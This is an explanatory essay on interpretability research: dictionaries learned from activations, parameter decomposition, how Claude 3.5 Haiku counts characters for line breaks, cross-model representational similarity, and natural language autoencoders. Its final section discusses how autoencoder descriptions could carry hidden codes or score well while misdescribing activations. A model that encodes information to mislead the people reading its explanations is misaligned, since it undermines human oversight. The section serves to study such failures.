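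Choosing a dictionary because its entries are easy to describe might lead to a less faithful one. When Ghosh and colleagues built dictionaries from activations selected to be as varied as possible, instead of at random, a language model could describe the entries more accurately in 79% of comparisons. But those dictionaries were worse at preserving the original model's predictions.

Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several sizes and use whichever suits the task. Peng and colleagues think that larger dictionaries, with more entries active at once, will converge on the atoms. Paulo and Belrose found some evidence against this when letting more entries be active made two runs agree less. But they tested a small model with a fixed dictionary size, and Peng and colleagues recommend increasing dictionary size and the number of active entries together. Repeating the two-run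 test on a large language model while increasing both would show whether the stable core keeps growing or most of the list still depends on chance.

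## Finding concepts through the computations that use them

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from a network's activations, without using information about what the network does with them. Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023), in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, explain that this approach assumes that the variables in Olah's comparison with software are directions, that every activation is a weighted sum of them, and that researchers can look for them in activation data alone. But if very different dictionaries describe the same activations almost equally well, those data may not be enough to choose between them.

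Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq argue in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) that researchers also need information about the network's computations. They distinguish the features of the activations, which describe patterns in the activations, from the features of the model, which its computations use. They suggest that the model's features are the ones that give the simplest diagram of what affects what inside the network.

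### Patterns that the network ignores

Suppose a small network predicts a household's energy bill by estimating the cost of lighting from the length of the day and the cost of heating from the temperature outside, then adding the two. The network has no concept of a season, and it would add up the costs in the same way on an unusually warm day in January. But an autoencoder trained on its activations could still learn entries for "early spring" and "late autumn", because the inputs trace a loop over the year, with March colder than September even when the days are equally long. Steering might not expose the mistake, since strengthening "early spring" would also change the network's representation of the temperature, and with it the predicted bill.

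The opposite can also happen, when a direction that the network uses doesn't stand out in the activations. Here is a network of three neurons that squares the whole numbers from 0 to 3:

$$x^2 = \text{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-2)$$

For an input of 3, the neurons have the values 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The next layer reads only one direction, (1, 2, 2). If the four inputs are equally common, the activations vary most along a different direction, (0.78, 0.57, 0.26), about 36 degrees away. Principal component analysis would pick out this second direction, although nothing later in the network reads it.

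In such a small network, the right direction is easy to find from the output weights. It would be much harder to find in an example from Chughtai and Bushnaq, where a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions, using ten neurons for each. The functions have to share neurons, and each may have only one direction that matters later.

Several readers objected that dictionaries could be useful anyway. One argued that a dictionary may contain the right features even if it divides them up differently from the network, and that researchers could reconstruct the network's version from its later computations. Bushnaq replied that the same defence would apply to neurons, which also contain all the information, and that if researchers must look at later computations to find the network's features, the activations were not enough. The reader answered that entries such as "red square" and "red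 circle" are much easier to understand than neurons, and that we can still work out the effect of "red" by looking at both. Bushnaq's point about later computations seems right, but it doesn't show how often dictionaries mislead people about real language models, and the reply to another reader concedes that the argument is not conclusive.

### Concepts that don't fit into one dictionary

Bushnaq has since argued that a network's concepts may not form a dictionary. Suppose a layer with two numbers represents size as (1, 0), furriness as (0, 1), and a sheep as (0.6, 0.8). We can describe the activation for a sheep as 1 times "sheep", or as 0.6 times "size" plus 0.8 times "furriness". Adding all three gives (1.2, 1.6), twice the real activation. Yet the network may use all three concepts. One step might recall facts about sheep, while another checks for furry animals to warn people with allergies.

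In Bushnaq's example, a network represents a thousand animals in a space of fifty attributes. A step that looks up facts about elephants has fifty connections if researchers describe the activations in terms of attributes, while a step that reads size has a thousand if they describe them in terms of animals. A critic objected that only the attributes are real features, because each animal is just a combination of them. Bushnaq answered that every feature is also a combination of neurons, and that researchers who described the network only in neurons would struggle to recognise the step about elephants.

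If cases like this are common in language models, as Bushnaq suspects, a larger dictionary won't solve the problem. Bushnaq proposes splitting the network's weights into simple pieces, then inferring the concepts from the directions these pieces read from and write to.

### How parameter decomposition works

The simplest weight matrix to split is one that doubles both numbers in its input:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

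The first piece on the right turns the input (2, 2) into (4, 4), and the other turns it into (0, 0). Given (3, −3), the first produces (0, 0) and the other produces (6, −6). If all inputs are of these two kinds, we can delete one piece for each input without changing the result. But if the inputs look like (2, 0) and (0, 3), we should give each 2 in the original matrix its own piece instead. So the best way to split the weights also depends on the activations.

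Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply this idea to a whole language model. Their method has four steps:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a leftover $\Delta$, which makes the total exact: $W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$. Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.
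2. Train a second network to give each piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each token.
3. Multiply each piece by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, and run the network. A piece with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while one with an importance of 0 can be weakened by any amount.
4. Adjust the pieces and their importances so that the predictions stay close to the original ones. At the same time, penalise the total importance, the size of the leftover, and pieces that are important on many tokens.

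The network has to work with any permitted values of $m_c$, not only with all the unimportant pieces removed. Without this rule, we could invent one piece for each training text, designed to produce the right predictions for that text. Each text would need only its own piece, and the leftover would make the sum exact. But we would learn nothing about how the network works, because the pieces would just be a lookup table. The rule excludes this table because switching on some of the pieces invented for other texts would ruin the predictions.

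The first version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, needed a lot of compute because each component could be as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), from the same team, uses the smaller pieces described above and picks the values of $m_c$ at random. It recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks better than the first version and worked on somewhat larger networks. But random choices rarely include the most damaging combinations, so the 2026 method adds an adversary that searches for them.

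### Splitting a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, which seems to be the largest language model anyone has decomposed as a whole in this way. They split its 24 weight matrices, but not the roughly 39 million parameters that convert tokens to and from activations. The method used about 10,000 of the 38,912 pieces they allowed, and processing each token required an average of 205 of them.

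To show how much of the model the pieces capture, the team compared the decomposed model with earlier stages of the original model's training. A score of 10% means that it predicts text only as well as the original did after a tenth of its training:

| Version of the model | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82.4% |
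| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

A sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries scored only 10% on GPT-4 while replacing a single layer, so the result in the last row may be less poor than it looks. This comparison is rough because the two models are very different.

The adversary exposed a more serious weakness. After 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations, it changed the predictions by 0.83 in KL divergence, a standard measure of difference where 0 means no change. After 320 steps, it changed them by 40.2, so weakening some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces destroys the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible attack, since an adversary can combine many tiny effects that would never matter in practice. But they want more robustness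 than this and suspect it is achievable, though they don't know how much is enough.

The method does best on economy. As the researchers raised the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual amount, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number of dictionary entries in use rose almost in proportion to the dictionary's size. The steady count suggests that the number of pieces in use depends on the model rather than on how many the researchers make available, although two runs could still find different pieces.

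Some of the pieces would be difficult to identify from activations. One pair makes the model attend to the most recent tokens, and both are important on more than 96% of tokens. A list of the texts that activate them would include nearly all text, so, like Lewis Smith's loop counter, they have a clear role but no useful label. Their weights are also spread over several *attention heads*, the units that move information between tokens, so studying one head at a time would reveal only part of the mechanism.

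The pieces also allow simple edits. One piece reads a direction that is active at the start of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". The team changed the direction this piece writes so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o". The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, and the team admits it chose an easy case.

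The explanations of whole behaviours are less complete. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with 55% probability. The researchers found 14 pieces that can make this prediction if everything else is removed, but they fail completely when an adversary controls the other pieces. For a shorter version of the text, an explanation that allowed for the adversary needed 162 pieces. These explanations also trace only how strongly one piece influences another, so nobody could run them as a program in place of the model.

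In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team says the method is more or less ready for the models people care about. It also acknowledges that the method would have trouble separating several mechanisms in one layer if they were all active on every token. Both statements could be true, but the first still needs to be tested on a much larger model.

### How a language model counts characters

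The best example of working out concepts and computations together is a study of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how the model decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed width. In one example, lines can hold at most 50 characters and the current one has 42. Adding " tin" would bring it to 46, which fits, but adding " aluminum" would bring it to 51. The model receives only a list of tokens, so it has to learn how long each one is, count the characters so far, infer the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

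The researchers first tried probes and interventions without a dictionary but made little progress. They later realised they had been training probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. A dictionary of 10 million entries gave them better candidates. One entry was active when the current line had about 35 to 55 characters, and another when it had about 45 to 65. Ten such entries covered the whole range. Others responded to the width of the previous line, the space remaining, or a next word that wouldn't fit.

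Two neighbouring entries were usually active at once, which suggested that the entries together described a curve. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between these averages. In those dimensions, the counts lie in order along a twisting curve. A linear probe could still predict the count very accurately ($R^2$ = 0.985), so the probe result alone might have suggested that the model stores the count along a straight line. Replacing one count's average with another's within the six dimensions changed whether the model started a new line.

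To understand why the model uses a curve, the researchers looked at the attention heads that compare the count with the line width. A head computes a score by multiplying a list of numbers from the current token by a list from an earlier token, entry by entry, and adding the products. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, the score would be the count times the width. A count of 45 would then score 2,250 on a 50-character line and 4,500 on a 100-character line, although only the 50-character line is nearly full.

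A circle solves this problem. Suppose each character is worth 2 degrees, so that a count $i$ and a width $k$ lie at angles of $2i$ and $2k$ degrees. If a head first turns the count forward by five characters, the score is

$$\cos\big(2^\circ \times (i + 5 - k)\big)$$

The score is highest when five characters remain, whatever the line width. On a single circle, though, the peak is broad, and a count ten characters away still scores 0.94. The model's curve twists through more dimensions, which makes nearby counts easier to distinguish.

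Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work much like this. Before a head turned the curve, the directions for count and width were only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the similarity was close to 1 for counts slightly smaller than the width. One head responded similarly whether 5 or 17 characters remained, but others turned the curve by different amounts, and the heads' combined output distinguished the two cases.

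Near the end of the network, the space remaining and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions. When the two are plotted against each other, a straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't, so the last step is simple. A flat boundary based on the average activations could rank a real line break above a non-break 91% of the time.

The dictionary entries had already revealed the outline of this algorithm, from counting characters to estimating the remaining space and checking the next word. But they made the comparison step look like many separate rules, such as one linking "35 to 50 characters so far" with "previous line 40 to 60 characters long". The geometry replaces these rules with one rotation and explains why it works for many widths. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces and connections in the dictionary's description a "complexity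 tax". They could avoid this extra complexity only because they knew the model was counting characters. For an unfamiliar concept, researchers wouldn't know which values to average or how to order them.

### How much a cleaner shape helps

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a similar curve, close to a helix, for character counts in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the three dimensions that contained it made line breaking much worse. They then trained the model to bring its activations closer to a perfect helix, without feedback on whether its line breaks were right. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary fine-tuning.

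But copying the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. Training had evidently changed something outside those three dimensions that the model needed to benefit from the improved helix. The experiment supports the idea that the model uses the helix, but it also shows that a shape the model uses may only partly explain how it works.

In another experiment, Todd and colleagues asked Llama questions such as "What month is four months after June?" According to earlier work they build on, Llama adds 6 and 4 as ordinary numbers, using circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, rather than moving around a circle of twelve months. The original model answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but its accuracy across sums up to 96 was 36.3%. Someone who found a circle of months in the activations and looked no further would have the wrong concepts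 for this computation.

### Whether concepts still come first

These cases are good evidence that researchers should not try to complete a list of concepts before studying the computations that use them. Researchers learned what the model uses the character-count curve for by examining the attention heads that rotate it, and a list of months would not have shown that Llama adds in tens.

They don't show that computations should come first, either. The line-breaking team needed candidate concepts from a dictionary before it could interpret the attention heads. In parameter decomposition, researchers need activations to choose how to split the weights, as the doubling matrix shows, and they must read texts to learn that a piece responds to emoticons. One reader of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* similarly argued that the same weights might separate A from B safely in one setting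 and dangerously in another, so nobody can judge whether the weights are safe without knowing what A and B are.

Splitting the weights wouldn't settle every dispute about concepts. For example, we could read the two-neuron XOR network as counting or as computing OR minus AND. Its first weight matrix is already a single simple piece, which adds the two inputs and sends the total to both neurons, and its output weights form another single piece. Since neither needs to be divided further, the method would probably leave both readings open. It would at least identify the total as something the network computes, which both readings require.

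So the claim that concepts come first is too strong, because finding concepts and explaining computations depend on each other. An explanation of an algorithm still has to specify its variables, but often the best evidence for those variables is how the network uses them. Goodfire now does both kinds of work, and argues for parameter decomposition on the grounds that reading activations doesn't explain the computations that produced them. In practice, where to start also depends on the size of the model. Nobody has yet decomposed the weights of a model as large as Claude 3.5 Haiku, so researchers who study such models usually have to start with imperfect concepts and correct them as they learn what the computations do.

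## Comparing concepts between models and with people

Researchers can check a candidate concept by studying how one network uses it, and by looking for the same concept in other networks or in people. A concept that many networks learn separately is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. If people also have the concept, researchers already have a word for it.

Two systems can agree in which items they place close together or far apart, in which concepts they have, or in how they use those concepts. Similar distances don't guarantee similar use. The clock and pizza networks both place numbers on circles, so the distances between their inputs can match, but they add differently. Systems can also behave the same way when their distances differ. The two players of number scrabble can make identical moves, but the neighbours of 2 are 1 and 3 for the player who adds and 7 and 9 for the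 player who uses the grid.

### Comparing distances between four items

The third number in one model's activation has nothing to do with the third number in another's, and the two lists may have different lengths. Researchers therefore compare how the items relate to one another inside each model. Suppose model A represents four items with two numbers each, and model B uses only one:

| | dog | wolf | car | bus |
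|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (5, 3) | (5, 5) |
| Model B | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

We can't compare (5, 3) with 1, but we can compare the distances between pairs:

| Pair | Distance in A | Rank in A | Distance in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf | 1.0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| car, bus | 2.0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| wolf, car | 5.0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| dog, car | 5.8 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| wolf, bus | 6.4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
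| dog, bus | 7.1 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

*Representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, measures how well the two rankings agree. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2, and their squares add up to 12. With six pairs, the usual formula for the correlation between rankings gives

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 12}{6 \times (6^2 - 1)} \approx 0.66$$

where 1 means identical rankings. Both models separate animals from vehicles, but they disagree about whether the dog or the wolf is closer to the vehicles.

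The *mutual nearest neighbours* measure ignores most of this detail. For each item, we list its $k$ nearest neighbours in both models and calculate the share that appears in both lists. With $k = 1$, the dog's neighbour is the wolf and the car's is the bus in both models, so the score is 1. With $k = 2$ it falls to 0.75, and with $k = 3$ it has to be 1, because every list includes all the other items. So the same two models agree perfectly or only moderately, depending on the measure.

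A low score doesn't prove that two models have different concepts, either. As we saw with linear maps, two models can make identical predictions even if the distances between their activations differ.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks with different designs, training objectives and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only by its shadows on a wall. The shadows correspond to the photographs and texts used to train the networks.

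"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on more tasks were also more alike. It then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models their captions. For each picture, it checked whether the pictures closest to it in the vision model matched the captions closest to its own caption in the language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the better it matched the vision models.

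Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why different models might converge on similar representations. A model that has to perform many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from. A larger model is more likely to be able to express the best one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

They also describe an idealised world in which convergence would follow. Some learners make the similarity of two observations $a$ and $b$ match how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

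$$\log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

For example, if 10% of scenes contain a beach, 5% contain a parasol and 4% contain both, the two occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, so their similarity is log 8. If every event had exactly one picture and one caption, any two pictures would occur together as often as their captions, so a vision model and a language model of this type would learn the same similarities.

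Real pictures and captions don't match up so neatly. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also point out that agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

### Correcting the similarity scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that many similarity scores rise with model size even when there is no real similarity. Two sets of random activations can look alike if a model has many numbers for each item and researchers test few items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which makes deeper models more likely to score high by chance. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs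 of layers to compare, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

Their remedy is to shuffle the items, so that each picture goes with the wrong caption, and repeat the whole analysis many times. If $\tau$ is a score that shuffled data rarely exceed, the corrected score is

$$\frac{\text{score} - \tau}{1 - \tau}$$

or zero if the original score is below $\tau$. For example, if $\tau$ is 0.30, a score of 0.40 shrinks to 0.14.

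Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. It reduced the correlation between a measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports that the link between performance and similarity is limited to neighbour-based measures. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

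But the original test used 1,024 pictures, and *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a collection that small, a picture's nearest neighbour may be only vaguely related to it. In a larger collection, a vision model and a language model can make different but sensible matches. The vision model can match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car.

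When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the agreement between a vision model and a language model almost disappeared. On average, the models shared 1.35 of each item's ten nearest neighbours in the small collection and 0.08 in the large one. The measure alone can't explain this drop, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared between 35% and 62% of neighbours in the larger collections. Agreement between vision and language also stayed stable when the neighbourhood always included the nearest 1% of items, however large the collection. Gröger and colleagues had used neighbourhoods of roughly that size, so the agreement that survived their correction probably reflects broad categories.

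The trend may also be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones that did better on reasoning and knowledge tests didn't match vision models as well as the original trend predicted. The trend partly continued on two older tests of language modelling.

Longer captions increased the similarity between vision and language models, measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA), only up to about 100 to 250 words. RSA scores then levelled off at 51–58% of the level that vision models reach with one another. Within a single category of picture, the scores reached 77–85% of that level, so the two kinds of model share some fine detail as well as broad categories.

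### Translating between models without a dictionary

Models that process the same kind of data agree much more closely. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator that turns one model's embedding of a text (the list of numbers representing it) into another model's. They never showed it two embeddings of the same text, so it had to match the two models' embeddings by their overall arrangement.

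The translator sends embeddings from both models into a shared space and out again. Its training has three main requirements:

- The translations must be so much like the second model's real embeddings that another network can't tell them apart.
- An embedding translated there and back must end up where it started.
- The similarities between embeddings must survive translation.

Jha and colleagues tested the translators by finding which of 8,192 real embeddings was closest to each translation. For models built on different underlying networks, the closest one was correct 82–100% of the time, whereas using the untranslated embedding almost never worked. Removing any one of several parts of the method reduced accuracy to about zero. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations for the same task, which fits the theorem that models with the same outputs differ by a linear map.

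Training the translators was unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts. Translators trained on questions and encyclopedia text were right on 1% to 100% of medical records, depending on the pair of models. Translation to and from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, was right 0% to 72% of the time.

This is the best evidence here that distances are similar across models, at least for text models. It doesn't provide a list of concepts, because two models' representations can be matched without identifying the concepts in them.

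### Whether the agreement comes from the world or from people

Models may agree on concepts because their training data reflects human interests, so even strong agreement wouldn't show that those concepts are part of the world's own structure. People wrote the text that language models learn from and took the photographs that vision models learn from, usually of things they found worth photographing. Both kinds of model may have a concept of a chair because people use chairs, while a model trained only on protein folding might have no such concept. Adding satellite images or medical scans would broaden the data, but people also designed the instruments that produce them and chose where to point them.

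Wentworth's example of a gas in a box suggests that some concepts depend less on people, since any observer who wants to predict the gas would need to know its energy. That seems plausible for gases, but extending the claim to chairs is a much bigger step, and the tests of convergence have mostly used everyday objects and scenes.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation. Huh and colleagues themselves acknowledge that developers' preference for humanlike systems could produce some of the convergence, and that specialised systems might not converge. If human data cause the convergence, it could weaken in future models that learn mainly from simulations or their own experiments.

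### Which concepts models share

To find out what models have in common, researchers have to break the similarities between them into parts. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that this requires an extra assumption, which for concept dictionaries is sparsity.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, assumed instead that similarities are sums of non-negative parts. They gave 22,248 pictures of objects to 162 vision models and described each model with 50 dimensions, such that

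$$\text{similarity of } i \text{ and } j \approx \sum_k w_{ik}\, w_{jk}$$

Here $w_{ik}$ is the nonnegative weight of picture $i$ on dimension $k$. A dog and a wolf might be similar because both have large weights on a dimension for animals. The team then scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models.

The highest score was 0.54. Repeating the analysis on a single model typically gave 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions varied a good deal between models. A model's architecture, size and accuracy didn't explain how much it shared with others.

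For a sample of dimensions, people then looked at the pictures with the largest weights and judged what the pictures had in common. Only 4% of the most widely shared dimensions made no sense to them, compared with 78% of the least shared. If researchers look only for concepts that appear in many models, they will mostly find concepts that people can already name.

Removing a model-specific dimension worsened the account of that model's similarities about as much as removing a shared one did. Some of the unnamed dimensions may be mixtures, since the method can't separate features in superposition, and a better method might make them recognisable. But for now, a large part of what these models represent is neither shared nor easy to describe. The evidence that models share concepts covers only some of their concepts, probably the ones researchers would have found first anyway.

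### Asking for the odd one out

Psychologists can't record a person's activations in as much detail as a network's, so they infer concepts from choices. In a common task, people look at three objects and pick the one that is least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third object affects which similarities matter. Tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, because both are food. If the third object is wine, people may pair it with the milk because both are drinks.

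The researchers give each object non-negative weights on a set of dimensions and adjust them until they predict people's choices. We can do this by hand with two dimensions, food and drink:

| | Food | Drink |
|---|---|---|
| tomato | 2 | 0 |
| milk | 1 | 2 |
| wine | 1 | 2 |
| table | 0 | 0 |

The similarity of tomato and milk is 2 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2, and both have a similarity of 0 with the table, so the table is the odd one out. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a similarity of 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, so the tomato is the odd one out. The same weights explain both choices and can predict choices nobody has made yet. Such predictions are essential because 1,854 objects form over a billion possible triplets. The full human dataset has 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

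*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024) used the same task on language models, including some that also process images. The researchers collected 4.7 million judgments and derived 66 dimensions for the 1,854 objects. As the title suggests, they consider these dimensions humanlike.

But the judgments only show how the model behaves. It might have learned from text which objects people group together, and it could give the right answers using concepts of its own, much as the adder plays tic-tac-toe without a grid. To show that the 66 dimensions belong to the model's ontology, researchers would still have to find them in its activations and check that the model uses them.

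*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) took representations from inside the language model Llama 3 70B and used them to predict people's choices. The predictions were less accurate than the rate at which people agree with each other, about 68%, and the representations seemed to diverge from human judgments on visual dimensions. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words and found a similar gap. The models' representations resembled people's for features that don't involve the senses or movement, but not for those that do.

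Mahner and colleagues predicted human choices from each half of a vision model's dimensions separately. Predictions from the more widely shared half were right 42% of the time and those from the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The more widely shared dimensions are therefore more humanlike, but neither half comes close to matching people.

The human dimensions are an imperfect reference for checking a model's because they, too, are only partly understood. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists labels for 66 of them. Some are clear, such as "animal-related" and "red". Others, such as "decay-related or grainy" and "coarse pattern or many things", look like attempts to name something that has no single word.

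### Comparing a model with a written taxonomy

A written taxonomy avoids that problem because someone has already defined its categories. In *abstraction alignment*, researchers check whether a model's confusions follow such a taxonomy. For example, one image classifier might give a photograph a 45% probability of being an oak, 40% of being a maple and 15% of being a shark, while another gives 45% to oak, 40% to streetlamp and 15% to shark. Both are equally uncertain, at 1.46 bits. When the probabilities are added up one level higher in the taxonomy, the first classifier gives 85% to "tree", and its uncertainty falls to 0.61 bits. The second classifier's uncertainty doesn't change, because oaks and streetlamps belong to different categories. If a model's uncertainty usually falls like this, its mistakes at least tend to stay within the human categories.

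Another method extracts a hierarchy from the model and compares it with the written one. Researchers average the activations for each class, join the two closest classes, and repeat until everything is in one tree. In the example with four items, both models would join dog with wolf and car with bus, which exactly matches a taxonomy of animals and vehicles. But the trees don't show that the dog is closer to the vehicles in one model and the wolf is closer in the other.

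Both methods can miss concepts that are not in the taxonomy. A vision model might group sharks, surfboards and lighthouses because photographs of them tend to contain a lot of blue. If it confuses a shark with a surfboard, abstraction alignment counts this as a departure from the taxonomy but doesn't reveal the concept behind the mistake. If the model never confuses them, the concept may not affect the score. A high score shows that a model's behaviour or distances fit the human categories, but it is little evidence that those categories cover the model's concepts. Most of the model-specific dimensions that Mahner and colleagues found would have no place in a taxonomy because nobody could say what they were.

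Ruthenis's point about cross-cutting hierarchies applies here too. The dimensions that explain human choices include "red" and "thin or flat", which both cut across animals, tools and food. A model that doesn't match a taxonomy might therefore be more like a person than one that matches it exactly.

### Whether they use the concepts in the same way

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains why none of these similarity scores can settle what a representation refers to. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Suppose part of a network is active for horses and also for cows at dusk. It may represent horses and sometimes make a mistake, or it may represent "horse or cow at dusk". Even if two networks were active on exactly the same pictures, that match wouldn't show which of these either one represents. The paper suggests a more active, task-based analysis of what a system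 does with the representation.

If a system uses a concept consistently, different tasks should reveal the same structure. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) tested this with 30 items. People and language models listed features of each item in one task and, in another, chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. The structure was consistent across tasks for people but not for the models. These models are now several generations old, so the study is more useful as an example of how to test for consistent use than as evidence about current systems.

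*Model stitching* is a more direct test of whether one network can use another's representations. Researchers train a linear layer to connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, then check whether the combined network works. Huh and colleagues describe several successes. In one, a single linear map connected a vision model to a language model, and the combined model could caption images and answer questions about them.

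Stitching is better evidence than a similarity score, but it shows only that the second network can use the first network's information, not that the first used it for the same purpose. A stronger test would change the same concept in both networks and check whether their behaviour changed in the same way. Nobody can make such a precise change to a concept in a person's head, so comparisons with people will have to rely on how they use the concept across many tasks.

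## Putting a model's concepts into human language

Even when a network and a person share a concept, researchers have to recognise it and find words for it. A description helps only if readers take it to mean what the concept means in the model. Suppose a language model has a concept that is active whenever a statement contradicts something earlier in the text. A researcher looks at a few examples, all of them lies, and labels the concept "lying". The label fits those examples, but readers will wrongly expect the concept to be active for a lie that is consistent with the earlier text, and inactive when someone honestly corrects an earlier mistake.

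### From an activation to text and back

A dictionary entry usually gets its label from a reading of the texts that activate it. A *natural language autoencoder* produces a description directly from an activation. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that the code in the middle is ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds such autoencoders for three Claude models.

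Each one consists of two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The second, the *reconstructor*, reads only that description and tries to produce the original activation. Training has three steps:

1. Another model reads snippets of text and summarises what a language model would probably need to keep track of at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to go from the summaries back to the activations.
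2. The verbalizer then describes new activations, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild them.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors, while the reconstructor learns to reduce its errors on those descriptions. Steps 2 and 3 repeat many times.

The score compares the result with a trivial strategy:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstructions}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean activation}}$$

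For example, if the two errors are 0.15 and 0.50, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the first step and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

### What a good reconstruction proves

The verbalizer receives only one activation, not the original text. A good reconstruction therefore shows that the activation contained certain information and that the description preserved it, but not that the words in the description have their usual meanings.

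Suppose the two copies learn to use "dogs" for recipes and "recipes" for dogs. The verbalizer turns a recipe's activation into a paragraph about dogs, the reconstructor turns the paragraph back into the recipe's activation, and the score is perfect. Relabelling doesn't affect the score, just as it didn't matter in the theorems, but it would mislead a person who read the paragraph.

A description can also score well without explaining anything by copying the input. The reconstructor is made from the model's own early and middle layers, so it could recompute the activation from a description that quoted the whole input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw descriptions that quoted parts of the input, but full copying wasn't possible because they trained on activations from texts longer than the maximum description length.

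They also tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the information isn't hidden in the exact wording or order. But this test can't detect a code that swaps dogs and recipes, because the swap would survive translation.

Researchers later tested whether training would correct such mistakes. They started it from deliberately bad summaries, such as a claim that a recipe was about dogs. The resulting autoencoders reconstructed activations almost as well as ones that started from plausible summaries, yet 99.3% of their statements were implausible. Even with a plausible start, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. It is unclear whether these results hold for larger models, but they are a strong reason not to treat the reconstruction score as a measure of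 whether the statements are true.

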